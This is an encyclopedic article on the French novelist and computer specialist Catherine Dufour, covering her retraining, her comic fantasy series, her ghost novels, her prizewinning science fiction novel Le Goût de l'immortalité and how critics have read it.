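# Catherine Dufour: computer engineer and French science fiction author

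## Who is Catherine Dufour, and how did she come to computing and writing?

Catherine Dufour, born in Paris in 1966, is a French novelist, short story writer and computer engineer. She is best known for *Le Goût de l'immortalité* ("The Taste for Immortality", 2005), a science fiction novel that won several of the main French prizes in its field. She began in 2001 with *Quand les dieux buvaient* ("When the Gods Drank"), a comic series in four volumes. She has since also written ghost stories, non-fiction and a biography of Ada Lovelace, the Englishwoman many credit with the first published computer program. She and other science fiction authors founded Zanzibar, a collective that uses fiction to think about possible futures. In 2019 she still had a salaried job in a university library.

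### From business school to the library

Dufour came to computers fairly late. She took a scientific baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam for mathematics and science students, and went on to business school, reportedly HEC, the most prestigious in the country. Then she worked in education. In the mid-1990s, as home computers and the internet reached the French public, Dufour, then about thirty, resumed her studies to learn computing. Afterwards she built digital libraries. The order of these steps is clearer than their dates. The exact year she changed trades is uncertain, as are the dates of her work in education and digital libraries.

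Calling Dufour an engineer requires some caution. L'Atalante's *Catherine Dufour*, an author page from one of her publishers, describes her as a "computer engineer". Barcelona City Council's *Catherine Dufour* uses the same term, but it is a rough translation that switches from "she" to "he" within a few lines and lists a story collection among her novels. OpenAgenda's *Déchiffrer nos futurs avec Catherine Dufour* (2022), the announcement of a public talk, uses *informaticienne*, the ordinary French word for a woman who works in computing. None of the three names a school or diploma.

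That gap matters more in France than elsewhere. French law reserves the full title *ingénieur diplômé* for graduates of accredited schools, but anyone may call themselves an *ingénieur*, and employers apply the word freely to skilled technical jobs. It is safest to say only that Dufour retrained and then did technical work for a living. English-language accounts sometimes call her a "computer scientist", which suggests research, but her known work in computing was practical.

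From 2014, Dufour ran communications and cultural events at the library of Paris 8, a public university in Saint-Denis, just north of the capital. The best evidence for this job is her signature on *ADA, loved coding* (Dufour, 2019), a two-page article on Lovelace in *1024*, the bulletin of the French learned society for computer science. The signature confirms her job title as of November 2019, but the evidence that she started in 2014 is weaker.

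By then she was a head of communications, so her day job was no longer in computing. There was some continuity, since she had gone from building digital collections to finding an audience for a university's books and events. In biographies from these years, "computer engineer" refers to her training and earlier trade.

It is unclear whether she still works at Paris 8. In April 2022 OpenAgenda introduced her as an author and *informaticienne* without naming an employer, but this is weak evidence that she had left, because event organisers usually focus on an author's books to attract an audience.

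### The first books

Her first book came out about five years after she changed trades, when she was thirty-five. The French book supplier SIDE lists *Blanche Neige et les Lance-Missiles* ("Snow White and the Missile Launchers") as a 234-page paperback published by the small house Nestiveqnen on 1 June 2001. It was the first book in the series *Quand les dieux buvaient*, which L'Atalante describes as humorous and inspired by Terry Pratchett, the English author of the Discworld novels.

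Sources disagree on the dates of that series. L'Atalante gives 2002 to 2007, while *Littérature de l'imaginaire française* (Burki and Dunyach, 2023), a reading list by two specialists in the field, gives 2001 to 2009. The series began in 2001, since SIDE's date is for a particular printing with its own trade number. The 2002 date is an easy mistake because the book won its first prize that year. The fourth volume dates from 2007, and the 2009 end date probably includes the paperback reissue, for which Dufour rewrote the four volumes and combined them into two.

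Computing was in these books from the start, at least as a joke. The title of the second volume, *L'Ivresse des providers* (also 2001), puns on *l'ivresse des profondeurs*, the "rapture of the deep" that overcomes divers. "Provider" was then a common French word for a company that sold internet access.

Dufour's short fiction followed a different route into print, one typical of the genre in France. According to Quarante-Deux, a French site that catalogues science fiction, her story "Je ne suis pas une légende" ("I Am Not a Legend") first ran in April 2003 in issue 30 of *Bifrost*, a magazine for enthusiasts. Its title is a reply to Richard Matheson's vampire novel *I Am Legend*. Le Bélial', the specialist house behind the magazine, included the story in Dufour's 2008 collection *L'Accroissement mathématique du plaisir*. In 2011, eight years after the story first appeared, the large publisher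 Gallimard reissued the collection in its mass-market science fiction paperback series.

After *Outrage et rébellion* in 2009, Dufour published no science fiction or fantasy novel for nine years. In L'Atalante's *Interview Catherine Dufour ENTENDS LA NUIT*, from October 2018, Nicolas Winter suggested that she had taken a detour, but she disagreed. She said she had kept publishing short stories, most of them science fiction, and that in the early 2010s she had met "some very cool people" at Fayard, a large general publisher, and stayed.

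Dufour turned to non-fiction with Fayard, which published her *Guide des métiers pour les petites filles qui ne veulent pas finir princesses*, a careers guide for "little girls who don't want to end up princesses", in 2014. According to the Médiathèque de Vire Normandie's library record, the book covers more than fifty professions, including *informaticienne* (computer specialist), and for each it pairs a pioneer with a woman of today. Its practical details include recommended studies, starting salary and, less usually for a careers guide, life expectancy.

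In the same interview, Dufour said she was working on a biography of a woman pioneer in computing, a book on the Bataclan (the Paris concert hall) and a collection of stories. The biography came out in 2019 as *Ada ou la beauté des nombres*, and a collection, *L'Arithmétique terrible de la misère*, followed in 2020. She also published the fantasy novel *Danse avec les lutins* in 2019, the year she signed herself as an employee of the Paris 8 library.

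### How the French sort these books

French publishers, librarians and prize juries group Dufour's fiction under *littératures de l'imaginaire*, "literatures of the imagination". The term covers science fiction, fantasy and supernatural fiction. The closest English term is "speculative fiction".

Burki and Dunyach divide the field in the usual way. Their first list is for horror and the *fantastique*, where the supernatural breaks into an otherwise ordinary world. In Guy de Maupassant's *Le Horla* (1886–1887), for example, a respectable man begins to suspect that something invisible lives in his house with him. The science fiction list starts with Jules Verne's *Journey to the Centre of the Earth* (1864). The last list is for fantasy and what the French call the *merveilleux*, the marvellous, where magic belongs to the world of the story and the characters have no reason to be shocked by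 it.

Dufour is one of only four authors on the adult lists with entries in all three groups; the others are Michel Pagel, Francis Berthelot and Estelle Faye. Burki and Dunyach put *Entends la nuit* and *Au bal des absents* under the *fantastique*, *Quand les dieux buvaient* and *Danse avec les lutins* under fantasy, and *Le Goût de l'immortalité*, *Outrage et rébellion* and her two main story collections under science fiction. Both compilers know her, since they sat on a prize jury with her in 2024. That might have influenced their decision to include her, but it gives them little reason to favour one genre label over another.

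The labels are imprecise, though. L'Atalante describes *Quand les dieux buvaient* on its author page as "humorous science fiction", although Snow White and Merlin both appear in its titles. Story collections are even harder to classify, because one volume can contain both futuristic and supernatural stories.

English uses "fantasy" for both the French *fantasy*, a borrowed word, and the *fantastique*, for which it has no better word. In the English version of her 2018 interview, Dufour calls *Entends la nuit* "pure fantasy". The novel is about the dead who have never left Paris, and she names the folklore collectors Claude Seignolle and Arnold van Gennep among her sources. She is describing the *fantastique*, which is where Burki and Dunyach put the book.

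A French reader can often tell a book's genre from its publisher. Nestiveqnen, Mnémos, le Bélial' and L'Atalante are known mainly for the *littératures de l'imaginaire*. Larger general publishers tend to put such books in a named series, or *collection*, that indicates the genre. Gallimard's paperback of *L'Accroissement mathématique du plaisir* is number 408 in Folio Science-Fiction, while Fayard published the careers guide in its Documents series. Libraries separate the books less strictly. *Autrices de science-fiction d'expression française* (2024), the French national library's list of women science fiction authors, includes two of Dufour's books, and the library keeps both in its reading room for literature in French.

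### The two main prizes

The Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire is a jury prize that covers the whole of the *imaginaire*. It dates from 1974 and is the oldest French prize for these genres still running. File 770 (2024), an American news site for science fiction fans, translated the organisers' description of the prize's scope. It includes what they ironically call the "bad genres", mixtures of those genres, and *transfictions*, which are general novels with an unrealistic element. The translation lists the genres as "science fiction, fantasy, fantasy", which shows how hard *fantastique* is to translate.

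In 2024 the jury had nine members, including Dufour and its president, the novelist Joëlle Wintrebert, and was assisted by a secretary who was not a member. It gave awards in ten categories. Books written in French and translations compete separately, as do novels and short fiction, so one author can win for both a novel and a story, as Dufour has. There are also categories for young people's novels, translation, graphic design and essays, and the jury can give a special prize to work that fits no other category.

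Members of the French national science fiction convention, a gathering of readers and professionals, choose the winners of the Prix Rosny aîné by vote, much as members of the World Science Fiction Convention choose the better-known Hugo Awards. The prize is named after J.-H. Rosny aîné, whose *Les Xipéhuz* (1887) is among the earliest works on Burki and Dunyach's science fiction list. It covers only science fiction written in French, a narrower field than the Grand Prix's, so Dufour's fantasy and ghost stories are not eligible.

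*Le Goût de l'immortalité* won both a Grand Prix and a Rosny. A handful of specialists choose the Grand Prix winner after comparing books across several genres. Convention members vote for the Rosny, so a book's chances depend on how many of them have read it and liked it enough to vote for it. This favours titles that the most committed readers already know.

### Main books

For the series, the years run from the first volume to the last. Otherwise each date is that of the first edition.

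| Year | Title | Publisher | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | *Quand les dieux buvaient* ("When the Gods Drank"), four volumes | Nestiveqnen | Comic fantasy |
| 2005 | *Le Goût de l'immortalité* ("The Taste for Immortality") | Mnémos | Science fiction |
| 2008 | *L'Accroissement mathématique du plaisir* ("The Mathematical Increase of Pleasure") | Le Bélial' | Short stories, science fiction and *fantastique* |
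| 2009 | *Outrage et rébellion* ("Outrage and Rebellion") | Denoël | Science fiction |
| 2014 | *Guide des métiers pour les petites filles qui ne veulent pas finir princesses* | Fayard | Careers guide |
| 2018 | *Entends la nuit* ("Hear the Night") | L'Atalante | *Fantastique* |
| 2019 | *Danse avec les lutins* ("Dances with Goblins") | L'Atalante | Fantasy |
| 2019 | *Ada ou la beauté des nombres* ("Ada, or the Beauty of Numbers") | Fayard | Biography |
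| 2020 | *L'Arithmétique terrible de la misère* ("The Terrible Arithmetic of Poverty") | Le Bélial' | Short stories, science fiction |
| 2020 | *Au bal des absents* ("At the Ball of the Absent") | Seuil | *Fantastique* |
| 2024 | *Les Champs de la Lune* ("The Fields of the Moon") | Robert Laffont | Science fiction |

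## What fantasy and ghost stories has she written?

Dufour's fantasy *Blanche Neige et les lance-missiles* begins after the weddings that usually end fairy tales, and things have gone badly since. As SIDE describes the 2021 reissue, Snow White has become a dictator and the Magic Mirror has gone senile. Sleeping Beauty is now a lesbian, and Donkeyskin, a princess from one of Charles Perrault's tales, has fallen in love with Cinderella's prince. God has started drinking, which is presumably the source of the series title, *Quand les dieux buvaient*.

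Much of the comedy comes from showing what happens to stock figures after their tales end. A fairy-tale princess gains a kingdom, but the tale stops before showing how she governs it. A mirror that always tells the truth is frightening, but it becomes more like an elderly relative when it starts losing its memory. Dufour also adds out-of-place technology, such as the missile launchers in the first title and the internet providers in the second. Because fairy tales are set in no particular year, a single modern object is enough to bring them into the present, and a queen with missiles instead of a poisoned apple looks like a head of state.

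Terry Pratchett used a similar mixture in his Discworld novels. He gave a city of wizards and trolls a police force, a newspaper and a bank, and made jokes about how they would have to work there. His *Witches Abroad* (1991) comes close to Dufour's premise, since its villain is a fairy godmother who rules a city by forcing people to act out fairy tales. Dufour didn't necessarily take the idea from him, as many writers have wondered what follows a happy ending.

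Dufour is clearly interested in Terry Pratchett. Author Wars, an English-language book database, lists an undated essay by her called "Terry Pratchett, l'humour est-il soluble dans la fantasy ?" ("Is Humour Soluble in Fantasy?"). French headline writers use "soluble" to ask whether two things can mix.

### Merlin and the gragons

The second half of the series moves on to King Arthur. Mélanie Rebeaud's master's thesis at the University of Lausanne, *Blanc comme la neige noire des cauchemars* (2012), compared Dufour's Merlin with the Merlin of medieval texts. Rebeaud thought readers would be wrong to dismiss the novel as lightweight, and her best evidence is the names.

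One passage concerns a king called Guortigirn, who succeeded "that moron Constant". Constant was murdered by his own bodyguards, and Guortigirn has had them hunted down and killed, yet hordes of greedy, lice-ridden people keep droning on that he is a usurper. A reader unfamiliar with Arthurian legend sees a bad-tempered ruler grumbling about his subjects.

Readers who know Geoffrey of Monmouth's history of the kings of Britain, written in the 1130s, get a second joke. Guortigirn is Vortigern, and Rebeaud points out that his family tree is the same as in Geoffrey's history. There, Vortigern arranges the murder, executes the killers and takes the crown, so the lice-ridden hordes are right if Dufour's king is equally guilty.

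Constant's brother Uther, the future father of Arthur, goes by the name of Pengragon instead of Pendragon, because dragons are called "gragons" throughout the series. Dufour keeps a medieval detail here, since Geoffrey also treats the name as one that Uther adopts.

Other jokes work in the same way. Dufour says Arthur is as gentle as a boar with haemorrhoids, and Geoffrey's readers would have associated Arthur with a boar. His sister is called Morigena, which sounds like the French verb *morigéner*, to scold. It is also an old Brittonic name meaning "born of the sea", and the name Morgan, as in Morgan le Fay, comes from it.

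Rebeaud looked for medieval sources, so her examples favour jokes that have one, and the book must contain many others. But the borrowing was deliberate. Rebeaud reports that Dufour consulted Geoffrey and the French romance writer Chrétien de Troyes before writing the book.

The resemblance goes beyond names. In Robert de Boron's early thirteenth-century *Merlin*, a council of demons tries to create an Antichrist, and one of them rapes an innocent girl, who gives birth to Merlin. Medieval authors then had to decide whether he served the devil or God. In Dufour's series, where God drinks, Rebeaud reads Merlin as abandoned by both God and the devil, which leaves him with free will.

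### Four volumes, then two

| Volume | Title | Year | Paperback of 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Blanche Neige et les lance-missiles* ("Snow White and the Missile Launchers") | 2001 | *Blanche Neige et les lance-missiles* |
| 2 | *L'Ivresse des providers* ("The Rapture of the Providers") | 2001 | *Blanche Neige et les lance-missiles* |
| 3 | *Merlin l'ange chanteur* ("Merlin the Singing Angel") | 2003 | *Blanche Neige contre Merlin l'enchanteur* |
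| 4 | *L'Immortalité moins six minutes* ("Immortality Minus Six Minutes") | 2007 | *Blanche Neige contre Merlin l'enchanteur* |

Nestiveqnen published all four volumes, and Le Livre de Poche, a mass-market imprint, published the two rewritten paperbacks. *Blanche Neige et les lance-missiles* is the title of both the short novel of 2001 and the paperback that combines it with its sequel. *Blanche Neige contre Merlin l'enchanteur* ("Snow White versus Merlin the Enchanter") contains the third and fourth books, though its title suggests a fifth. The new title also loses the pun on *l'ange chanteur* ("the singing angel"), which sounds almost the same as *l'enchanteur*.

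The later dates are secure. Author Wars' *Blanche Neige contre Merlin l'enchanteur* records Nestiveqnen copyrights of 2003 and 2007 in the paperback, and Rebeaud gives the same two years. The paperback has 667 pages. The database copy is from a second printing in August 2009, three months after the first, so either the book sold well or the first print run was small. Nestiveqnen reissued the opening volume on its own in 2021. At 252 pages, the reissue is far too short to be the combined edition, but it is unclear whether it uses the original or the rewritten text.

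The first volume won the Prix Merlin, run by the association Présences d'Esprits, in 2002. BDFI, a French database, lists the win in *Récompenses décernées l'année 2002* under novels of "fantasy or *fantastique*". The same list includes a special jury prize at the Imaginales, a fantasy festival in Épinal, for Patrick Couton, who translated Pratchett into French. Dufour was therefore writing for readers who already knew this kind of humour in their own language.

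The prize category also counts against L'Atalante's label of humorous science fiction. The publisher itself seems inconsistent about the genre, since its page for a later novel, *Danse avec les lutins*, compares that novel with *Blanche Neige* and presents it as her return to fantasy. "Comic fantasy" is the better description.

Dufour published *Le Goût de l'immortalité*, the novel that made her name in science fiction, in 2005, between the third and fourth volumes of her fantasy series. In 2007, the year she completed the series, she also published *Délires d'Orphée* ("Orpheus's Ravings"), a short novel for Club Van Helsing, a multi-author series about monster hunters.

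### A dead man with a permanent contract to offer

*Entends la nuit* (2018) was her first novel with L'Atalante, Pratchett's French publisher. It has at least the outline of a love story. It introduces Myriam, who is twenty-five and has a master's degree in communications, an absent father and a mother who depends on her. She takes an IT monitoring job at a company in Bercy, a business district in eastern Paris. The offices are run-down, the computers have surveillance software, and the managers behave like old-fashioned British gentlemen.

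One of them, Duncan Algernon Vane Tempest, Earl of Angus, died a hundred and fifty years ago. He takes an interest in Myriam over the internet, gets her a permanent contract and finds her somewhere to live. She accepts, half indignant and half attracted. Myriam also has a secret, related to paying for her mother's cancer treatment.

The English version of Dufour's 2018 interview with L'Atalante mistranslates the French word for Vane, *lémure*, as "lemur". The word comes from the *lemures* of ancient Rome, the restless spirits of the dead. Dufour kept finding ancestors behind the goblins, elves, trolls and vampires in the folklore she read, and she wanted to describe "the common denominator of all our fears". The publisher's summary ties her dead to the stone of buildings. Vane is Myriam's suitor and, in effect, her boss and landlord, since he also finds her lodgings.

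In December 2014 Dufour wrote about *Fifty Shades of Grey* for the monthly *Le Monde diplomatique*. A reviewer who signs as Boudicca, quoted in L'Atalante's *Praise for ENTENDS LA NUIT*, traces *Entends la nuit* to an article in the same monthly on *Fifty Shades* and the vampire romance *Twilight*. Boudicca also reports that the publisher promoted the novel as a "humorous anti-*Twilight*". In both bestsellers a young woman of modest means falls in love with a rich and dangerous man, and his money is part of his charm. In *Fifty Shades* he buys the company she works for.

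Dufour keeps this arrangement but changes the heroine's motives. Asked in the interview about Myriam's love for Vane, she replied that if anyone in the book is in love, it is Vane. Myriam acts mainly out of curiosity and greed. Dufour thought love between a poor girl and a rich man was impossible, because wealth "has nothing to do with individuals" and works as a caste system.

Dufour's view of the office is a little bleaker than her reviewer's, because it makes Myriam one of the lucky ones. The reviewer, Boudicca, saw a company where managers and colleagues constantly watch everyone and cost-cutting leads to absurdity, and added that real firms use these methods. When the interviewer suggested that this world was crushing, Dufour answered that it was simply the world of work, seen from the better side. Her young employees have contracts, heating, a canteen and paid holidays, which she described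 as perks that had become hard to get.

The book is more than satire. Dufour said Paris was her favorite character, and she talked happily about the ghosts she imagines there, such as Proust in the Tuileries and monks digging in the Luxembourg Gardens. The title echoes the last line of Baudelaire's poem "Recueillement", in which the poet tells his sorrow to listen to the night walking. Boudicca also noticed lines from Shakespeare's Richard III.

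*Entends la nuit* won the Prix Masterton, a *fantastique* prize named after the British horror writer Graham Masterton. Its publisher, L'Atalante, quotes three warm reviews from 2018. Nicolas Winter, who also conducted the interview, found the novel "addictively funny", and Allan, at the website Fantastinet, called it a must-read. Boudicca, the most measured of the three, thought it risky to attempt something between a straight romance and a parody, but judged that Dufour had managed it "rather well". L'Atalante chose these extracts and made two cuts in Boudicca's, so any complaints would have been left out. The prize is better evidence that people outside the company liked the book.

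### A bomb in Scrougne

Seven months later, in May 2019, L'Atalante published *Danse avec les lutins*. The title plays on *Danse avec les loups*, the French name of the film *Dances with Wolves*, which concerns the American conquest of the Plains peoples. The novel also deals with conquest. A cross between ogres and dwarves, called "dwogres" in L'Atalante's English summary, have colonised almost the whole planet, killed off half of the native peoples and reduced the rest to poverty.

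Two fairies, the last survivors of an age when everyone used magic, tell the story. They live in a big, stinking city called Scrougne. The publisher says it has that name because Ankh-Morpork, the main city of Pratchett's Discworld, "has already been taken". The fairies' friends, a woodland spirit and a river spirit, have a son named Figuin, who suffers badly from racism and poverty.

Then an immensely rich banker arrives who wants to be richer. He plans to turn one half of the population against the other and sell weapons. For this he needs a lost, suggestible boy to blow himself up in the middle of a neighbourhood party, and he picks Figuin. The boy is to carry a staff of sapient pearwood, the magical timber that is a running joke in Pratchett, whose walking Luggage is made of it.

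The subject is far more serious than a senile mirror, but Dufour's method has hardly changed. She again puts something modern among the fairies, this time terrorism and the grief that follows it. This may well be the book on the Bataclan that she mentioned in the 2018 interview, since it includes a massacre at a party, but L'Atalante's page does not mention the concert hall, where gunmen killed ninety people in November 2015.

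The novel won two prizes in 2020. *2020 Prix Imaginales Winners* (2020), a report in the American science fiction magazine *Locus*, lists it as best French novel. A jury of journalists, critics and other specialists chose the winners from the previous year's fantasy. The organisers announced the results online because they had cancelled the festival.

The other was the Prix Bob-Morane, named after the hero of a long series of French-language adventure novels. According to Locus' *2020 Prix Bob Morane* (2020), Dufour won the category for novels written in French, ahead of five other finalists. The 2020 contest does not fit BDFI's classification of the prize in 2002 as one for science fiction, since Dufour's winning book was about fairies and one of the other finalists was the crime writer Karine Giebel.

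Le Livre de Poche published a paperback in June 2021. Its blurb, reproduced in SIDE's *Danse avec les lutins*, quotes Claude Ecken's review in *Bifrost*. Ecken praised Dufour's verbal inventiveness and bite, and remarked that she attacks a wide range of politicians and businessmen. In the blurb this remark is a compliment, but a less friendly critic could make it a complaint, since a banker who starts a race war to sell guns is an unsubtle villain.

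### The haunted house and the rent

*Au bal des absents* followed in 2020 from Seuil, a large general publisher. The 216-page book combines a haunted house with present-day money worries. In French, *absents* can mean missing people or dead ones, so the title suits a thriller as much as a ghost story.

Anyone who sets a novel in a haunted house has to explain why the characters don't leave, and being broke is a good explanation. Stephen King made a similar point in *Danse Macabre* (1981), his study of horror, where he read the film *The Amityville Horror* as a story about a family whose house is ruining them financially. Dufour had already used financial need in this way in *Entends la nuit*, where Myriam, she said, has "no room for manoeuvre".

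The two ghost novels did less well at the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire than her science fiction had. Author Wars' page on *Au bal des absents* lists a nomination for best French-language novel, but its bibliography of Dufour marks both that book and *Entends la nuit* as a "nomination below cutoff". This probably means the jury considered both books and shortlisted neither.

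## What has she written in science fiction, and how was it received?

*Le Goût de l'immortalité* (2005) was Dufour's first science fiction novel. She had written three comic fantasies and wanted to get away from them. She later said the novel had no emotion, a lot of politics and "an abundant and very complicated plot that nobody understands, not even me". She also said she had "calibrated" the book for men.

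An unnamed woman looks back on a life in China that runs from the twenty-second century to the twenty-fourth. She grew up in Ha Rebin, evidently a future Harbin, as the daughter of a Manchu prostitute. Much of her story concerns cmatic, an entomologist from northern Europe who spent time with her when she was an adolescent. He had come to China to investigate a disease that people thought had died out a century earlier, and he risked catching it himself.

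The narrator tells all this in one long letter. Dufour took the form from Marguerite Yourcenar's *Mémoires d'Hadrien* (1951), in which a dying Roman emperor writes to the young Marcus Aurelius, and she tried to recapture its rhythm. Yourcenar's emperor begins "Mon cher Marc", and Dufour's narrator also writes to a man called Marc. Unlike Hadrian, who is preparing for death, she has already died once and doesn't want to die again.

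In *Le corps en devenir et la machine de guerre*, the literary scholar Sophie Beaulé (2014) quotes a warning from the opening pages. The narrator tells Marc to expect neither sincerity nor impartiality, because she killed her mother and nobody can discuss that without lying. Beaulé finds both love and hatred in the narrator's feelings for cmatic, but the letter is the reader's only evidence for either, and the narrator has admitted to lying in it.

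### Potions made of souls

Poisonous water in a swimming pool killed the narrator when she was a girl. Her mother, who had caused the death by accident, could not accept it and gave her potions of immortality. The potions partly worked, and the girl went on thinking and talking for two centuries in a body that never grew up.

The potions contain human souls, which come from a trade in people. A healer called iasmitine runs it. The mother hid all this from her daughter, including that she was now one of the living dead. The narrator eventually killed both women.

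She hated the trade in souls, but she still wants them. Marc controls what the novel calls "popular units of compassionate care", and he can supply her with souls until she gets a new body to house her brain. She tells him that life is a terrible drug. Her letter looks like a memoir, but it is also a request, so she has a practical reason to make Marc feel sorry for her.

Almost everything around the healer's magic potions is technological, though souls are odd in science fiction and the healer would fit easily into Dufour's fairy-tale comedies. Most people in this China have organic prostheses and have undergone what the narrator calls "prenatal genetic fiddling". Her own genes are unaltered, but her mother still ordered her from a procreation centre.

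Because of pollution, the rich live at the top of towers and the poor live on the ground. The rich eventually cut all contact with the poor, and epidemics then drive the poor into the cellars. An underground network forms there to help people with the viruses, but it becomes a dictatorship led by an androgynous, sociopathic cyborg named path, who attacks the towers.

The powers above ground are just as dangerous. An organisation called the "international association of territories" creates a racist, murderous transgene, a piece of engineered genetic material. The association's blunder leads to mass poisoning, the takeover of a state and cmatic's death. According to Beaulé, the same chain of events leads to iasmitine's trade in people. A mother's desperate remedy for one child therefore depends on the association's crime.

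Some of this future is much more familiar. The state wants births, so it promotes heterosexual couples, and a marriage market finds partners for people who cannot live as a couple. The narrator remarks that nothing has changed, except that the Network makes the search look a little smoother. This was hardly a prediction in 2005, when plenty of French people were already looking for partners online.

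### Eggs with a capital letter

In the novel, Dufour capitalizes the words for natural things but not the names of people and places, which is why cmatic, iasmitine and path look like misprints. Beaulé quotes a sentence that calls cmatic "an Egg: full of promise and shaped like a zero".

The joke depends on the capital letter. In a world of "copyfruits" and "pseudo-skin", a real egg deserves respect, so the comparison first reads as a compliment and then stops being one. The novel also has "Légumes-like", or imitation vegetables, where the capital L presumably refers to the real vegetables they replace.

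Beaulé gives Marc as the only exception among proper names. His name may be capitalized because of Yourcenar, or because the narrator wants something from him. But the rule can't be quite that neat, because Beaulé's own quotations also capitalize *Réseau*, the Network. A computer network isn't natural in the usual sense, though the narrator may see it that way because she has spent most of her long life in the virtual world.

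### A cyborg without metal

Beaulé's article compares four novels by women writing in French, including one by Dufour, whose narrator Beaulé calls both a cyborg and a zombie. The heroine of Marie Darrieussecq's *Truismes* (1996) turns into a sow, and the heroine of Ying Chen's *Espèces* (2010) becomes a cat. In Sylvie Bérard's *La Saga d'Illyge* (2011), a contaminated drug causes an artist to produce a male clone of herself.

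The theory comes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, and from Rosi Braidotti, who developed their ideas for feminism. Its central idea is that societies sort people into fixed categories, such as man and woman or child and adult, and that a person whose body changes enough to no longer fit can disturb the categories themselves.

Beaulé also uses "cyborg" in a special sense, following the American theorist Donna Haraway. The word ordinarily means a living body with machine parts, but in 1985 Haraway used it as an image for whatever blurs the line between human and machine or between nature and culture. The narrator fits Haraway's sense because her genes are natural but she came from a procreation centre, and because she lives largely online. The potions then made her a zombie, which also blurs the line between living and dead.

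Beaulé argues that the narrator disturbs the family, because she kills her mother and, as a girl's corpse, will never have children. She also does not share the official enthusiasm for couples and births, and she describes love as a psychosis or a brief mental illness. Her letter exposes the traffic in people and the powers behind it. Beaulé thinks the narrator disrupts the system only briefly before it recovers.

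This explains well why a zombie belongs in a novel about pollution and genetic engineering. One girl's body bears the effects of large organisations' crimes, and she is still there two centuries later to describe them. Beaulé is less persuasive when she presents the change as a liberation. The narrator exposes the trade in souls but asks for more souls in the same letter. She also doesn't want to stay between categories, since her great wish is to be fully human again, including her body.

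Beaulé knows this, as she describes both the request and the wish. She could reply that Haraway's cyborg is "completely without innocence", a phrase she herself applies to the novel, but it is still strange for a rebel to need the trade to continue.

The evidence for the feminist side of the reading is weaker. Beaulé concedes that Dufour and Bérard give less attention to the condition of women than the other two novelists do. The narrator is also childless because she died young, not because she refused motherhood. Dufour's remark about calibrating the book for men does not rule out a feminist reading, but it suggests that she had other concerns.

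### Is it cyberpunk?

French journalists often call the novel cyberpunk, a term for science fiction that sets advanced technology in a harsh, unequal society. In 2023 the technology site Numerama listed it among fifty science fiction books of this century and treated it as a landmark of French cyberpunk, though some scholars doubt that France ever had such a genre.

Simon Bréan, a historian of French science fiction, explains in *Hanter la machine* (2017) that cyberpunk was first of all a North American movement of the 1980s, led by William Gibson and Bruce Sterling, and that it had lost its coherence by the early 1990s. No French movement continued or challenged it, even though Gibson's and Sterling's novels came out in French quickly, often in the same year as the originals, and Gibson got enthusiastic reviews. French writers mostly borrowed the imagery later, and Laurent Genefort described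 his own cyberpunk novel, *Rézo* (1993), as a homage.

Bréan quotes a harsher verdict by Alexandre Marcinkowski, who surveyed the French books in 2014. Marcinkowski found them functional rather than poetic, with hardly any of the piled-up metaphors and invented words of the American model. He was judging mainly books from the 1980s and 1990s. Dufour's novel would have fit his description poorly, because invented words such as "copyfruits" and "sensisex" are among the first things a reader notices in it.

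Critics also use "cyberpunk" for a set of themes, whoever the author is. The definition that Bréan takes from *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* includes global powers that rule through information networks, and bodies altered by machines, drugs or biological engineering. *Le Goût de l'immortalité* has nearly all of these elements. The definition also makes virtual reality central, which fits the novel less closely because the narrator's fate depends on poison and potions, although she is active in the virtual world.

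Dufour's narrator, who already has access to the network, also differs from Gibson's characters in wanting a better body. The hackers of classic cyberpunk tend to despise the body as "meat" and prefer the network.

In this respect she is closer to the French books that Bréan discusses. He argues that their authors kept tying machine intelligence to human bodies and emotions. In Claude Ecken's *La Mémoire totale* (1985), for instance, a computer works in symbiosis with a foetus's brain and becomes truly intelligent only when a man's consciousness passes into it. Bréan does not discuss Dufour, though, and his argument about artificial intelligence applies only loosely to her undead girl. Ecken himself reviewed *Le Goût de l'immortalité* for the magazine *Bifrost* in January 2006.

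The book's date also complicates the cyberpunk label. Bréan thinks that after the 1990s it became hard to call any book strictly cyberpunk, because the genre's images had spread everywhere and French authors increasingly liked to mix genres. The word fits Dufour's setting but gives a misleading idea of her models, since the one she acknowledged was a historical novel about a Roman emperor. Natacha Vas-Deyres, who studies science fiction at Bordeaux Montaigne University, calls the book dystopian, a vaguer term but one that is harder to dispute.

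### Four prizes in two years

In 2006 the novel won the Prix Bob-Morane, the Prix du Lundi and the Prix Rosny aîné, which convention members vote on. In 2007 it won the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, which a specialist jury awards.

Critics described her prose as dense and precise, and her humour as ferocious and disillusioned. Some thought her sharp turn from fantasy had brought something new to French science fiction. The construction is the obvious obstacle for readers, because Dufour gives each main character a detailed life story and it takes a while to see where the story as a whole is going.

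### Punk in 2320

Bréan observes that French science fiction of the 1980s had more in common with the "punk" in cyberpunk than with the "cyber". The same is true of Dufour's next science fiction novel, *Outrage et rébellion* (2009). It is set in western China in 2320, in a world much like that of *Le Goût de l'immortalité* and at roughly the time when that novel's old narrator would be writing her letter. A boarding-school pupil called Marquis in effect reinvents punk, an angry kind of music that unites the students against their supervisors.

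The title sounds like a list of criminal charges. In French law, *outrage* is insulting a public official and *rébellion* is resisting one by force, and prosecutors often bring the two charges together.

Dufour's model this time was *Please Kill Me* (1996), Legs McNeil and Gillian McCain's history of punk, which is built almost entirely from interviews. Musicians, managers and hangers-on take turns describing the same concerts, fights and overdoses. They frequently contradict one another, and no narrator settles who is right.

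Oral history suits a school revolt, because everyone who was there will later claim an important part in it. The form also contrasts sharply with the previous novel, *Le Goût de l'immortalité*, which has a single witness who admits that she lies. The witnesses in the oral history are just as unreliable, but few admit it, and some were too drunk at the time to know whether their accounts are true.

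Dufour wrote *Outrage et rébellion* in a much cruder style to match, which must have shocked readers who expected more of the Yourcenar manner. The novel does not appear among her prizewinning books.

### Pleasure and poverty

Dufour's two main story collections and her biography of Ada Lovelace have mathematical titles. *L'Accroissement mathématique du plaisir* (2008) takes its name from a story about the extreme emotion a person can feel in front of a work of art. Doctors call a similar reaction Stendhal syndrome, after the novelist's account of his palpitations in Florence. The title adds the comic idea that the feeling could be measured and increased.

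Her most successful story, "L'Immaculée Conception", is about pregnancy. It won the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire for short fiction in 2008, a year after her science fiction novel won a Grand Prix. Accounts of Dufour's work usually class the story as fantasy.

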